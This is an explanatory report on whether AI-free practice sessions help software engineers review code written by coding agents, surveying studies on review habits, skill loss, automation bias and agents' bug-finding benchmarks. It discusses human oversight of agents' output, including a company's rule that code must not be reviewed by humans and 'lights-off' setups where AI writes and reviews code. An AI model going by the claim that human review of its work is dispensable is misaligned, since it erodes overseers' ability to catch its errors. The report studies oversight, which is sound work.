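# AI-free practice for software engineers who review AI-generated code

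## What reviewers of AI-generated code do, and why some practise without AI

A coding agent, such as Claude Code, Codex or GitHub Copilot's cloud agent, is an AI system that edits files, runs programs and tests, and delivers a finished code change from a written request. Agents now write much of the code that software engineers used to write, and the engineers check it. Some engineers hold AI-free sessions, planned periods in which they write, read or debug code with all AI assistance off, because they hope to stay able to judge what the agents produce. Nobody seems to have measured directly whether the sessions help them do this, so the case for them relies on research on code review, unused skills and people who supervise machines.

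### How an agent's change reaches an engineer

Most software teams keep their code in a shared repository and do not let people change the main copy directly. A programmer makes changes on a separate branch, then opens a pull request, a proposal to merge them into the main copy. Code review means reading the proposed changes to decide whether they are correct, safe and fit to merge. Programmers reviewed each other's work this way long before AI agents existed.

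Agents fit into the same routine. According to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, the engineer types a prompt or assigns the agent an issue (a written description of a bug or a wanted feature). The agent then explores the code in its own temporary environment, edits files on a branch, and runs automated tests and linters (programs that flag suspicious or untidy code). It can open one pull request per task, and a session lasts at most 59 minutes. Since March 2026, according to GitHub's *Research, plan, and code with Copilot cloud agent* (2026), the engineer can read the full diff, the line-by-line record of what a change adds and removes, and send the agent back to work before opening a pull request.

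GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* warns that when the agent asks an engineer for review in a repository that requires approvals, that engineer's approval does not count, and another reviewer must approve before the merge. That reviewer may never have seen the original request to the agent.

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests on GitHub, in projects with at least 100 stars. They found no recorded review for 61% of them, and only AI tools had reviewed most of the rest. About 16% of the total had a recorded human reviewer. Some of the pull requests with no recorded review may still have been read, since the engineer who started the agent could have checked the diff and merged it without commenting. In repositories with both agent-written and human-written pull requests, 29% of the agents' had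 no recorded review, compared with 35% of the humans'. The two groups differed more in who reviewed them. People working without AI reviewers handled 25% of the reviewed human changes and 8% of the reviewed agent changes.

A recorded approval may not show how a change was reviewed or what conditions the reviewer set. In *Who Approved This?* (2026), a study of a financial technology startup, one engineer described having an agent read a change, checking the agent's findings, and then deciding whether to approve it. An engineer who works this way may miss problems that the agent missed. The same engineer approved two other changes on condition that a fix went in first, but the platform logged ordinary approvals and both changes went in without the fix.

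### What the engineer does with it

A reviewer who does the job properly has to understand what the change is for, read the code, predict how it will behave, notice what is missing, and decide whether to approve it. Gonçalves, Rani and colleagues (2025), in *Code Review Comprehension*, watched ten experienced reviewers think aloud through 25 reviews from their own queues. In nearly all the reviews, they began with the title and description, the linked issue, and the earlier discussion. They then read small changes from top to bottom, and either broke larger ones into chunks or started with the hardest or easiest parts. Some also ran the program. Only five of the 25 reviews ended in straight approval.

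As they read, these reviewers compared the change with the version they expected and their ideal version. One approved a change because it was close to what they had expected. The expected version probably matters most for noticing omissions, because a diff shows lines that were added or removed but not lines that should have been added. Reviewers base these expectations on programming experience, knowledge of the system, and what they agreed with the author beforehand. Colleagues had recommended several of the ten as great reviewers, so the study describes good practice and provides little evidence about average reviewers.

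Reviewers seem to rely more on their own reasoning when code comes from an agent. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, asked 239 practitioners matched questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests. For human work, 41% said that tests covering the risky behaviour most often satisfied them, and 28.5% said it was being able to reason through all the critical cases themselves. For AI work, 24% named tests and 55% their own reasoning. Fewer people asked for clarification on AI work (50%, compared with 71% for human work), since the person who typed the prompt may not know why the code looks as it does. More rewrote part of the logic as a check (20.5%, compared with 11%). Of the 158 who explained why AI work is harder to approve, 40.5% mentioned missing project context and 29% mentioned code that looks right but isn't.

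These answers come from a questionnaire, and they don't fit well with the sparse review records on GitHub. Respondents may have described how they review at their best. Still, GitHub's own advice is consistent with the standards they describe. Its *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here's how to review them* warns of code that "compiles, passes every test, and is wrong", and tells reviewers to pick the most critical path in the change and follow it from input to output.

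### From writing to checking

The best evidence on how the working day has changed comes from *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (Vella and Blincoe, 2026). In October 2024 and April 2025, the study surveyed professional engineers who used AI assistants, and 95 people answered both questionnaires. Of the 101 respondents to the second, 82% said they spent less time writing code and 2% said they spent more.

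The answers only partly support the idea that the hours went into code review. Among the 88 people whose task ratings could be matched, the rating for reviewing rose from 2.93 to 3.16 on a five-point scale where 3 means "about the same", a rise that could be due to chance. But the gap between the average scores for checking tasks (reviewing, testing, debugging) and creating tasks (designing, writing, restructuring) widened from 0.26 to 0.53 points (p = 0.006). Vella and Blincoe suggest that engineers don't think of much of the new checking as "review" because they do it while still steering the AI. They propose the name "supervisory engineering work" for directing the AI, evaluating its output and correcting it.

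Everyone in the sample was still using AI, close to half lived in New Zealand, and self-reports of time are rough. But logged behaviour shows a similar pattern. Vella and Blincoe cite an analysis of open-source projects by Xu and colleagues, which found that after Copilot arrived, core developers reviewed 6.5% more code and wrote 19% less original code.

Both sets of figures come from assistants that did less on their own than current agents do. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) observed 19 experienced developers using newer tools and split their supervision into seven stages: planning, monitoring, waiting, reviewing, teaching, fixing by hand, and updating the instructions and other material they reuse. They also found, in online discussions among developers, that several stages required developers to keep up their understanding of the agent's work.

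### The paradox of supervision

*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a "paradox of supervision" that arises as engineers write less code and check more. Using Claude well requires supervising it, which takes coding skill, but relying on it too much may erode that skill. Anthropic, which makes Claude, based the study on its own staff. It surveyed 132 engineers and researchers in August 2025, interviewed 53 of them, and analysed 200,000 transcripts of Claude Code in use.

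One engineer in the study worried much less about losing their skills for their own sake than about no longer being able to use AI safely on work they cared about. Another engineer now and then solves a problem by hand that Claude could certainly solve, because "It helps me keep myself sharp." Anthropic did not test whether this practice kept the engineer's skills sharp.

Some colleagues were unmoved. One agreed that their skills were atrophying but did not mind, since they could regain them if needed. Another rejected the talk of "getting rusty" because it assumes that coding will someday return to the way it was. That second reply is a good answer to someone who fears losing a trade, but it is a weak answer to the paradox, because an engineer who never again writes code by hand for a living might still need to know when an agent's code is wrong. It would resolve the paradox only if machines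 took over the checking as well.

Staff answered under their own names about their employer's product, so the study is a poor guide to how common either attitude is. The argument has to rest on its reasoning, and two of its steps are open to doubt. The first is that heavy use of AI erodes unaided skill, the ability to program without AI. This could mean that AI causes skill decay, which is losing an ability through lack of use, or that it hinders skill formation, which is gaining a new ability. A trial in which developers learned Trio, a Python library new to them, with or without AI help is evidence about skill formation but does not settle whether existing skills decay. Both problems are most plausible under delegation, which means having AI produce the code and accepting it with little or no study. Delegation was not yet the norm among Anthropic's staff, more than half of whom said they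 could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work.

The other doubtful step is the assumption that checking code takes the same skill as writing it. In *Stack Underflow*, Malouf (2026) describes taking a coding test after more than ten years of programming and getting stuck almost at once. He could have explained the solution, even taught it, but he could not write it out. This may be skill decay in an experienced engineer, or he may have lost the skill that agents now supply and kept the one that a reviewer needs. A single essay cannot settle which, and he did not test his reviewing.

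### Four things a session might preserve

"Skill" is too coarse a word for what goes wrong in a review. An AI-free session might preserve general programming skill, knowledge of a particular language or library, code understanding (knowing how one particular program works), or alertness while checking. A small example separates them. Suppose an engineer asks an agent for a function that lists a customer's unpaid invoices, fifty to a page, newest first, and the agent returns this Python code:

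```python
def unpaid_invoices(account_id, page=1, size=50, hidden=[]):
    """One page of the account's unpaid invoices, newest first."""
    invoices = load_invoices(account_id)
    for inv in invoices:
        if inv.paid:
            hidden.append(inv.id)
    unpaid = [inv for inv in invoices if inv.id not in hidden]
    unpaid.sort(key=lambda inv: inv.created)
    start = page * size
    return unpaid[start:start + size]
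```

The agent has also written a test, which creates one unpaid invoice, requests page 0 and gets the invoice back. The test passes, but the function has four flaws.

Page numbers begin at 1, so for the first page `start` is 50 and the function skips the first fifty entries in its list. A customer with twelve unpaid invoices sees none of them. To find this bug, the reviewer has to choose an input value and follow it through the arithmetic, which is a general programming skill that works the same way in any language.

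Python creates the empty list in `hidden=[]` on the first line only once, when it defines the function, and reuses it on every later call. Once the function has processed an invoice marked as paid, the invoice's number stays on the list. If the payment then bounces, the customer will not see the invoice again until the program restarts. An excellent Java programmer could trace every line and miss this because they don't know Python.

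Reviewers need code understanding to spot the third flaw, because nothing in the code itself shows it. Suppose that in this program `load_invoices` does not check who is asking, so every function that serves customers must first call `require_access(account_id)`. This one doesn't, so any logged-in customer can read another's invoices. A Python expert who joined the team yesterday would approve it. Code understanding can slip while general skill stays intact. In a controlled study with 16 participants, *ParallelPilot* (2026) tested a tool for tracking several agents at once. With the tool, participants finished more tickets and spent less effort on tracking, but some felt less familiar with the code. An hour of working by hand in the program might help with that, but programming puzzles presumably would not.

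Last, the function sorts by creation date from oldest to newest, the reverse of the order in its description. Any working Python programmer knows that `sort` is ascending by default, so a reviewer who misses this is skimming, perhaps because the test passes and the agent's last twenty changes were fine. This is automation bias, in which even a fully skilled reviewer can accept an automated system's output, or miss its errors, by relying on the system instead of checking.

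It is hard to see why an hour of programming without AI would stop an engineer from skimming code in a review two days later. Research on automation suggests that the reviewer's role is part of the cause. Endsley and Kiris, whom Vella and Blincoe cite, found that operators were slower to take over when an automated decision aid failed, and attributed this to the operators having moved from working on the problem to watching it. Adaptive task allocation would address that cause more directly by passing a task back and forth between machine and person, for instance by returning it to manual control for short periods.

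## What human reviewers catch, and what automated review can take over

Many reviewers say that they read AI-written code more carefully than a colleague's. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) used an eye tracker to test this. The 32 participants, most of them software developers, worked for 20 organisations in Europe and averaged seven years in the industry. Each reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines, with up to ten minutes per file.

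People had written all of the code, which the researchers took from versions of two popular open-source projects that predate ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot. The researchers labeled some segments as the work of "CodeForgeAI", a tool they had invented. Each label gave a date and the prompt that had supposedly produced the code. The researchers rotated the labels, so some people saw a segment with a label and others saw the same segment without one. Any consistent difference in how people read a segment should then come from what they believed about its origin.

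The eye tracker measured fixation time, the total time a reader's eyes rested on a segment, and the length of saccades, the jumps that eyes make between resting points. Saccades are shorter in line-by-line reading than in skimming. People spent longer on code with the AI label, but only when the code took some effort to read. The label made no real difference on very short segments. It added about 5 seconds on six lines with nested conditions, which took about 15 seconds to read, and 15 seconds, or 60%, on a 25-line segment. Saccades stayed about the same length with and without the label.

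Khojah and colleagues conclude that reviewers spent more time on the labelled code but didn't review it more thoroughly. That conclusion depends on jump length being a good proxy for thoroughness, which is debatable. A reviewer who rereads a suspicious condition three times, with jumps of ordinary length, would count as no more thorough than one who read it once. The paper also cites earlier eye-tracking work that linked longer looks at buggy code with finding more bugs, so the extra time may have helped.

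The experiment cannot settle this. The researchers planted faults, such as a wrong variable or function call, in both labelled and unlabelled segments, but they told participants that their performance would not be assessed and did not count the faults participants found.

The interviews afterwards suggest that people are poor judges of their own reviewing. Twenty of the 32 participants said the label had not changed their approach, yet they still tended to give labelled segments some extra attention. One test manager, who trusted AI code more than human code, reported paying little attention to the labelled parts unless there was time to spare, but the tracker recorded longer looks at those parts. The other 12 participants changed what they looked for based on the mistakes they expected from AI. Those who trusted AI more looked for untidy or inconsistent code, while those who trusted it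 less checked the logic. Since models change quickly, some may have been looking for the mistakes of older models.

Fourteen participants also used the prompt in the label, and several went back and forth between prompt and code to check that they matched.

### Counting what reviewers find

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, measured what reviewers catch by planting 48 issues in 12 small programs (six programs, each written in both Java and Python). They had 29 developers, nearly all working professionals, review the programs. The issues ranged from duplicated code and misleading documentation to logic bugs. Most concerned maintainability, meaning how easy the code is to understand and change. Functional defects made up 22% of the issues in the Java programs and 36% in the Python ones.

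The researchers analysed 72 reviews. In 24, the developer worked alone. In another 24, the developer started from a review written by GPT-4. In the other 24, the developer started from a flawless review listing every planted issue, which the researchers had prepared and passed off as AI output.

Developers found a median of 50% of the planted issues, whether they worked alone or started from GPT-4's review. GPT-4's review had already pointed out 42% of the issues on average, so the developers who started from it seem to have added little. Their reviews were longer, listing 11.8 issues on average against 7.7 for developers working alone, but two outside developers rated GPT-4's extra issues as less severe (1.6 on a three-point scale) than the planted ones (2.2). In one program, GPT-4 missed a bug in a function that converted numbers to hexadecimal using base 8 instead of base 16.

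GPT-4's review also narrowed where people looked. Developers working alone commented on 484 different lines in total, compared with 371 for those who started from GPT-4's review. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the automated review only after the reviewer has submitted their own comments.

Developers given the flawless review typically reported every planted issue, but they took as long as people working alone because they still had to check each comment against the code. This suggests that a much better AI reviewer would improve the final review, since people report correct findings. It does not show whether they would reject wrong findings, because the flawless review contained none.

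The sample is so small that GPT-4's review could have halved or doubled a developer's odds of finding a given issue. The researchers also did not present the programs as AI-written, and GPT-4 is far behind current models. Nobody seems to have run a similar experiment with AI-written code and a current agent as the first reviewer.

The developers had 3 to 35 years of programming experience, which made no detectable difference to what they found. This estimate is also imprecise, since ten more years could plausibly go with anything from 45% lower to 30% higher odds of catching an issue. The result is weak evidence against the idea that programming skill makes someone a good reviewer. But years of experience are a crude measure of skill, and someone with 20 years may have written very little code in the last five.

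Nobody seems to have compared reviewers who still write a lot of code without AI with reviewers who don't, which would be the more useful comparison. The closest thing is a theory. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) used AI models to sort the claims in a sample of 3,100 blog posts and Reddit threads, then built a causal model from them by hand. They propose that people who spend less time coding lose coding skill and, with it, review skill. As one practitioner put it, "How can you review what you do not yet know how to build?" They also propose that shallow reviewing limits the growth of review skill, which implies that careful reviewing is itself good practice. If that effect is stronger, an engineer might do better to spend an hour on one difficult review than on programming alone. Agarwal and colleagues offer both as claims for others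 to test, and their evidence shows only what practitioners believe.

Diomidis Spinellis (2026), in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, gives a reason why writing code might teach something that reviewing it doesn't. Someone changing unfamiliar code by hand must understand it first, or the change will probably fail. A reviewer whose agent has produced a change that passes its tests can approve it while wrongly believing they understand it. Spinellis cites psychological research on how badly people judge their own knowledge, including a study in which students overestimated how well they could explain everyday devices such as can openers. He has no data on programmers. If he is right, one benefit of an AI-free session is that it shows engineers which parts of a program they only thought they understood.

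### The case for leaving review to agents

If agents reviewed code better than people, there would be less reason to keep human reviewers sharp. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents have advantages no person can match. A human reviewer reads a diff, while an agent can work with the whole file, the test suite, the project's documentation and the history of every function involved. It can also fix the problem, rerun the tests and finish the review without waiting for someone to be available.

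Some companies already work without human code review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) quotes an instruction that the company StrongDM gives its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." By contrast, guidelines from the security organisation OWASP and the Debian project require human review of every pull request.

Public projects on GitHub do not seem to be following StrongDM. Agarwal and colleagues found that in mid-2025 more than half of the merged pull requests written by agents had no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen towards 14%, the usual rate for human-written pull requests. They warn that trends like this can reverse depending on who counts as a reviewer, because for 40% of agents' pull requests the only person who looked was the developer who had set the agent to work.

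Whether StrongDM's approach is sensible depends on how many bugs agents miss. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called CRBugBench to measure this in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*. "Lights-off" means that AI both writes and reviews the code, with little or no human supervision. The benchmark's 1,000 public tasks are past pull requests from 98 open-source projects, each containing a bug that people later confirmed. In half of the tasks, a human reviewer caught the bug before the merge, and in the rest, someone reported it afterwards. The agent receives the code as it stood at the time, without being told that there is a bug, and writes a review with its findings ranked by severity. Three AI judges then decide whether any of the top five findings matches the known bug.

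The best agent, running Claude Opus 5, found 71.9% of the bugs, and each review took about ten minutes and cost about $3. It found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of the ones they had missed. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, found 47.7%, and Opus 5 came out only five months later. The best agents have probably improved since.

Yang and colleagues report that people alone caught 50% of the bugs in their benchmark, and that people and the best agent together caught 82.1%. The 50% follows from how the researchers built the benchmark, with equal numbers of bugs that reviewers had caught and missed, so it doesn't measure how well people review code. The combined figure is also calculated, by counting every bug that people caught and adding the 64.2% of the rest that the agent caught. It is more informative that the best agent of July 2026 missed about one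 in five of the bugs that ordinary reviewers had caught in their normal work.

The benchmark contains only bugs that people eventually found, so agents get no credit for finding others. It also doesn't count false alarms, which take up reviewers' time.

### Where review agents fail

Yang and colleagues also estimated which features of a change or a bug are associated with the bug being detected, across the models they tested. The table gives the results as odds, holding the other features constant. A bug with a two-in-three chance of detection has odds of 2 to 1.

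| Feature | Odds that the agent finds the bug |
|---|---|
| Bug visible in the diff itself | 2.6 times those for a bug that needs other files, project knowledge or a test run |
| Severe bug | 1.9 times those for a less severe one |
| Change that mixes more kinds of edit, such as source code, tests and configuration | 0.8 times those for a more uniform change |
| Larger change | 0.59 times for each standard deviation of extra size |
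| Pull request that fixes an earlier bug | 0.52 times those for one that adds a feature |
| Bug that affects usability | 0.45 times those for a bug in basic functions |

Agents did much worse on private code. Yang and colleagues built 800 more tasks from two very large codebases at one company, which the models could not have seen in training, and detection fell by up to 25.5%. Only 22.8% of the bugs there were visible in the diff, compared with 46.1% in the public projects, which explains about a fifth of the drop. The researchers suggest that private code also depends more on specialised knowledge that models did not pick up in training.

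The agents opened the file that contained the bug in 95.6% of runs but reported the bug in only 56.2%, so they rarely failed because they looked in the wrong place. In a task from the Selenium project, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the pull request description both said it worked as intended. In another task, Opus 5 assumed the faulty line was correct and checked the rest of the file against it. The agents ran the code in only 8% of their steps. Running it helped Opus 5 catch a few bugs that other models missed, so a reviewer may add more by trying the program than by rereading the same lines.

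Some rules are not written down where an agent can read them. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports small tests, each using five Python functions with one planted bug per function. In one set, the bugs broke only the conventions of the code's field. One function divided an insurance premium by a fixed 365 days instead of the actual number of days. Another required aircraft maintenance only when both flight hours and flight cycles had passed their limits, when either should have been enough. Detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model and on how clearly the code implied the rule. Five functions are too few to give a reliable rate, but the pattern is consistent with the larger benchmark.

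Going by these results, a current agent would probably catch the faulty page arithmetic, the shared list and the reversed sort order in the function that lists unpaid invoices, since all three are visible in its code. The missing access check is harder to catch because the rule it breaks is elsewhere in the program. An agent that searched the other functions might work out the rule, but agents miss bugs of this sort more often.

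Combining several AI reviews did not help much. When GPT-5.6 Sol combined three independent reviews, detection of the bugs that people had missed rose from 49% to 53.6% if all three reviews came from Sol, and to 52.8% if they came from three different models, two from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. Both arrangements cost more than three times as much as a single review. If models from different companies made independent mistakes, combining them should have helped more.

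Agents do worse in several other studies than on CRBugBench, but those studies mostly measure agreement with people. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) found that ChatGPT repeated only 10% of the quality improvements human reviewers suggested, although about 40% of its additional points were meaningful. Chowdhury and Ferdous (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, found that projects merged 45% of the pull requests that only agents reviewed, compared with 68% of those that only people reviewed. That gap could arise because maintainers choose to review changes they already want.

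*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) examined 278,790 review conversations up to November 2025. Developers adopted 16.6% of agents' suggestions and 56.5% of people's. Developers may well ignore good advice from a bot, so the study's findings on what reviewers comment on are more useful. More than 95% of agents' comments concerned code improvements or defects, while people also asked why the code was written as it was, discussed tests and shared knowledge.

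### Whether agents' code needs less checking

Another version of the objection is that if agents introduce fewer bugs than people do, any reviewer has less to find. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026) compared 2,275 merged pull requests from five coding agents with 2,275 from people, all in Python projects with at least 100 stars on GitHub. They searched for later commits that fixed bugs, then traced each fix back to the commit that introduced the faulty lines. In every stage of the projects' use of agents, a smaller share of the agents' pull requests than of the people's contained a commit that caused a bug. The differences were negligible in size, and only the one in the last stage was statistically significant.

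This is decent evidence that merged code from agents was about as sound as merged code from people, but not that the agents' code would have been as sound without review. The projects had rejected 23% of the agents' pull requests, including 62% of those from Devin, so the comparison includes only the work they accepted. The researchers also did not match the two groups by task, and agents mostly did repetitive, well-defined jobs, which are easier to get right.

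The tracing method can also wrongly attribute a bug to a harmless cleanup because it was the last change to touch the line. Yang and colleagues used the same method to build their benchmark, and discarded more than a third of the matches after a model checked them. The data also end in November 2025. Agents have since become much better and taken on larger tasks, and the net effect on defect rates is hard to guess.

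### What would be left for people

Reviewers report that their work is already changing. Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 more in July and August 2026. Of the 322 who answered the question, 71% agreed that their reviewing had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. Fifty-six percent said they now spent more effort checking that a change addresses the right problem.

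Some respondents had shifted their attention to higher-level concerns because they trusted AI to deal with small errors, and others because they had too much to read. Most respondents (60%) said that oversized changes had become more common, while 13% said they had become less common. For reviews that were less thorough than respondents wanted, the figures were 47% and 19%. Respondents who used AI for reviewing did not find it easier to keep up. Fewer than one in ten of the developers invited took part, all at one company that encourages them to use AI, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere.

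Reviewers also seem to be taking on the role of instructing agents. Duma and colleagues classed 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests as instructions to an agent, compared with under 2% on human-written pull requests.

The evidence on agents' failures suggests which judgements people would keep, and these require different abilities. Deciding whether a change is worth making takes knowledge of the product, its users and what the team has agreed. Programming without AI would do little to build that knowledge, or to teach conventions such as the insurance and aircraft rules, which people learn from the field they work in.

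Spotting a broken rule that lies outside the diff, as with the missing access check, requires understanding the code. How much general programming skill helps with that understanding is a separate question.

To catch maintainability problems, reviewers need a sense of which code will be hard to change later. Yang and colleagues found that people were much better than agents at catching these problems, relative to how each did on other bugs, and worse at catching severe bugs. Engineers plausibly develop this sense by maintaining code they wrote themselves, but none of these studies tested where it comes from.

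The best remaining argument for keeping the skill of tracing code is that someone has to judge what the agents report. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 89% of those who had seen AI comments on changes they reviewed said they checked whether the comments were valid or relevant. Twenty-eight percent found AI feedback hard or slow to verify at least half the time. A reviewer who can't follow the code can only accept the agent's finding or ignore it. But checking a specific claim is easier than finding a bug unprompted, so it may justify less practice than finding bugs did.

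Agarwal and colleagues propose that reviewers who focus on intent and architecture understand the code less, even when they review carefully. One practitioner in their sample wrote, "We are not reviewing the recipe. We are tasting the dish." Reviewing at that level may depend on knowledge that people gain only by working on the code itself, although this is also untested.

How much people add also depends on when they see the agent's review. The 82.1% in CRBugBench combines the agent's findings with those of people who had reviewed the code without that agent's help. If reviewers read the agent's list first and then mostly look where it points, as the developers with GPT-4's review did, they may miss some of the extra bugs they would have caught on their own. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 46% of those who used AI for reviewing worried at least half the time that their own review had been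 insufficient after relying on it. Respondents had found helpful strategies for the other severe problems with AI review, such as missed bugs and long-winded comments, but none for overreliance. Reading the change before opening the agent's comments would at least be easy to try.

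## Which abilities weaken when AI writes the code

Programmers usually learn a language, library or codebase by writing code in it. If an agent writes the code, they may know less when they review it. Researchers have tested this mostly by having people complete a task with or without AI and then questioning them with the AI off. Some of these tests measure skill formation, and others measure code understanding, usually of a program that people have just produced. None of the experiments measured skill decay, which would require testing people on something they could already do, then again after months of AI use.

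### Learning a library with and without AI

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied 52 programmers learning Trio, a Python library for asynchronous programming, which lets a program start one job, such as fetching a record from a server, and get on with others while it waits. The participants came from a crowd-work platform, used Python at least once a week and had never used Trio. The study was part of Anthropic's fellowship programme. Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, though more than half had been coding for at least seven years.

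Participants had up to 35 minutes to write two short pieces of code: a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run, and a function that retrieves records and handles missing ones. The researchers randomly gave half of them a chat assistant running GPT-4o, which could see their code and write a complete, correct solution on request. The other half had only the instructions and web search. The researchers checked screen recordings because many people in the no-AI groups of earlier pilots had used AI anyway. Participants knew that a quiz would follow, but the researchers told them to work as fast as possible.

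The quiz had 14 questions worth 27 points and covered seven Trio concepts. Without AI, participants had to find errors in code, say what a piece of code does, and answer questions about the ideas behind the library. Shen and Tamkin left out code writing because they did not want to penalise syntax errors that a quick search would fix.

According to Anthropic, the AI group averaged 50% and the unaided group 67%. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The difference is about three-quarters of a standard deviation (d = 0.738, p = 0.010). If scores follow a normal distribution, a randomly chosen person from the unaided group would outscore one from the AI group about 70% of the time. With only 26 people in each group, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations.

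The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.391). Four people in the unaided group ran out of time on the second task, and nobody in the AI group did.

The gap between the groups was largest on the debugging questions and smallest on the code-reading questions. This matters for reviewers, who have to spot errors in code as well as understand it. But Shen and Tamkin did not plan this breakdown when they registered the study, so it is weaker evidence than the overall gap.

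### What the errors taught

Shen and Tamkin think the unaided group learned more because it ran into more errors and had to fix them. The median person in that group hit three errors, compared with one in the AI group. Of the 12 people who finished both tasks without any errors, only two worked unaided.

Many errors were typos, which teach little. Others are hard to fix without grasping how Trio works, such as the mistakes in these two lines:

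```python
trio.sleep(1)                 # should be: await trio.sleep(1)
nursery.start_soon(timer())   # should be: nursery.start_soon(timer)
```

Without `await`, Python sets up the one-second pause but never runs it, and prints a warning. In the second line, the extra parentheses call `timer` too early, so Trio receives the wrong kind of object and stops with an error. Someone who has puzzled over either message for five minutes will probably recognise the mistake next time.

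One of the quiz's seven concepts was how to debug code with a missing `await`, which the unaided group had already practised. This helps explain the gap in debugging but makes it less clear that the group became better at debugging in general. The evidence suggests that an engineer who spends an AI-free hour fixing Trio errors would get better at spotting Trio errors, but it doesn't show whether that would help them review an agent's change to a payment system.

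People who pasted the assistant's code scored about the same as those who typed it out by hand, so copying out an agent's solution is probably not a useful exercise.

### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched the recordings and sorted people in the AI group by how they used the assistant. The table covers 24 of the 26 people in that group.

| What the person did | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
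|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI generate code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only conceptual questions and wrote the code alone | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions, then handed over all the writing | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had the AI repeatedly debug or check the code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

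The 12 people who asked for explanations or concepts averaged about 69%, doing as well as the unaided group. The 12 who handed over the writing or the debugging averaged about 33%. The harm seems to come from delegation rather than from the assistant itself, since not everyone who had the assistant did worse.

However, the groups were very small, and Shen and Tamkin randomised only who had the assistant, so people chose how to use it. Someone who already half understands asynchronous code has less reason to have the AI write it. The people who kept asking the AI to debug were the slowest and scored lowest, but they may have asked because they were stuck. Anthropic says the patterns do not show cause and effect.

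Better evidence on that point comes from outside programming. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) cites a trial in high-school mathematics that varied the kind of help students received. Access to a standard ChatGPT interface raised practice grades by 48% but lowered grades on exams without AI by 17%. A tutor that gave hints also raised practice grades, without lowering exam grades. These results fit the pattern in the table, although high-school mathematics is very different from professional programming.

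The two people who scored highest let the AI write the code and then asked about it. If that result held up in a larger group, working through errors alone would not be the only way to learn a library.

### Understanding a program that an agent wrote

*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested how well students understood their code, rather than whether they learned new skills. In the study, 54 computer science students had 50 minutes to build a web game, a variant of noughts and crosses. They did not know they would be asked questions about their code afterwards.

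The researchers randomly assigned each student one of two assistants, both running GPT-4.1. One was an agent that edited the student's files, showed its edits as a diff to accept or reject, and summarised what it had done. The other was a chatbot that could not see the student's code and gave only generic snippets of up to five lines, so students had to write or adapt the code themselves. Balepur and colleagues used the chatbot instead of a group with no AI partly because students told not to use AI tend to use it anyway. Because the study compares two kinds of AI help, the gap between using an agent and using no AI could be larger than the gap it found.

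Students with the agent met more of the 15 criteria for the game and finished faster. Each student then answered 12 questions that an AI model had written about that student's program. They could not look back at their code, apart from short extracts in the questions. The agent group scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower (p < 0.002), a large difference by the usual conventions. The gap varied greatly by type of question.

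| Type of question | Agent group | Chatbot group |
|---|---|---|
| Which names and elements appear in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this code changed in a given way? | 74% | 75% |

The gap was widest on recognising one's own snippets, where the agent group did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. Of the abilities tested, this one matters least in review, because the reviewer has the diff on the screen and does not need to remember which of two equivalent versions it contains. Knowing what a piece of code is for is more useful, and the agent group was clearly worse at that too.

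Predicting the effect of a change is closest to what reviewers do, and the groups scored almost the same on those questions. Balepur and colleagues suggest that the questions may have been too easy, or that students can follow how a website behaves without knowing its code. The idea that they were too easy is not very convincing, because scores around 75% left plenty of room for a difference. But each student answered at most three of these questions, too few to measure the ability well.

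In the agent group, the seven students who accepted the agent's diffs file by file averaged 78% on the comprehension questions, while the six who let changes through by sending the next prompt averaged 62%. Care may not be the whole reason, because the careful reviewers had also done better on a web programming test before the task (71% against 60%). Even the careful reviewers scored lower on the comprehension questions, on average, than the students who wrote their own code.

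### Taking the agent away

After the questions, the students had 20 minutes to extend their games. They had to add a way to win by taking all four corners, colour the two players' symbols and add a reset button. Everyone now had only the chatbot, so nobody could have an agent write the code.

The agent group did about 4 percentage points better than the chatbot group, whereas it should have done worse if poor understanding makes code hard to change. The estimate is very imprecise, and the true difference could be anywhere from 16 points in the chatbot group's favour to 24 in the agent group's.

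Balepur and colleagues explain this with a path model, a set of regressions that splits a total effect into the routes by which it might arise. By their estimate, using the agent raised scores on the extension task by about 18 points because students started from better code, and lowered them by about 20 points because students understood that code less. A further 6 or 7 points came through neither route and could well be chance. The agent group scored higher overall, but among students who had done equally well on the original game, it scored lower.

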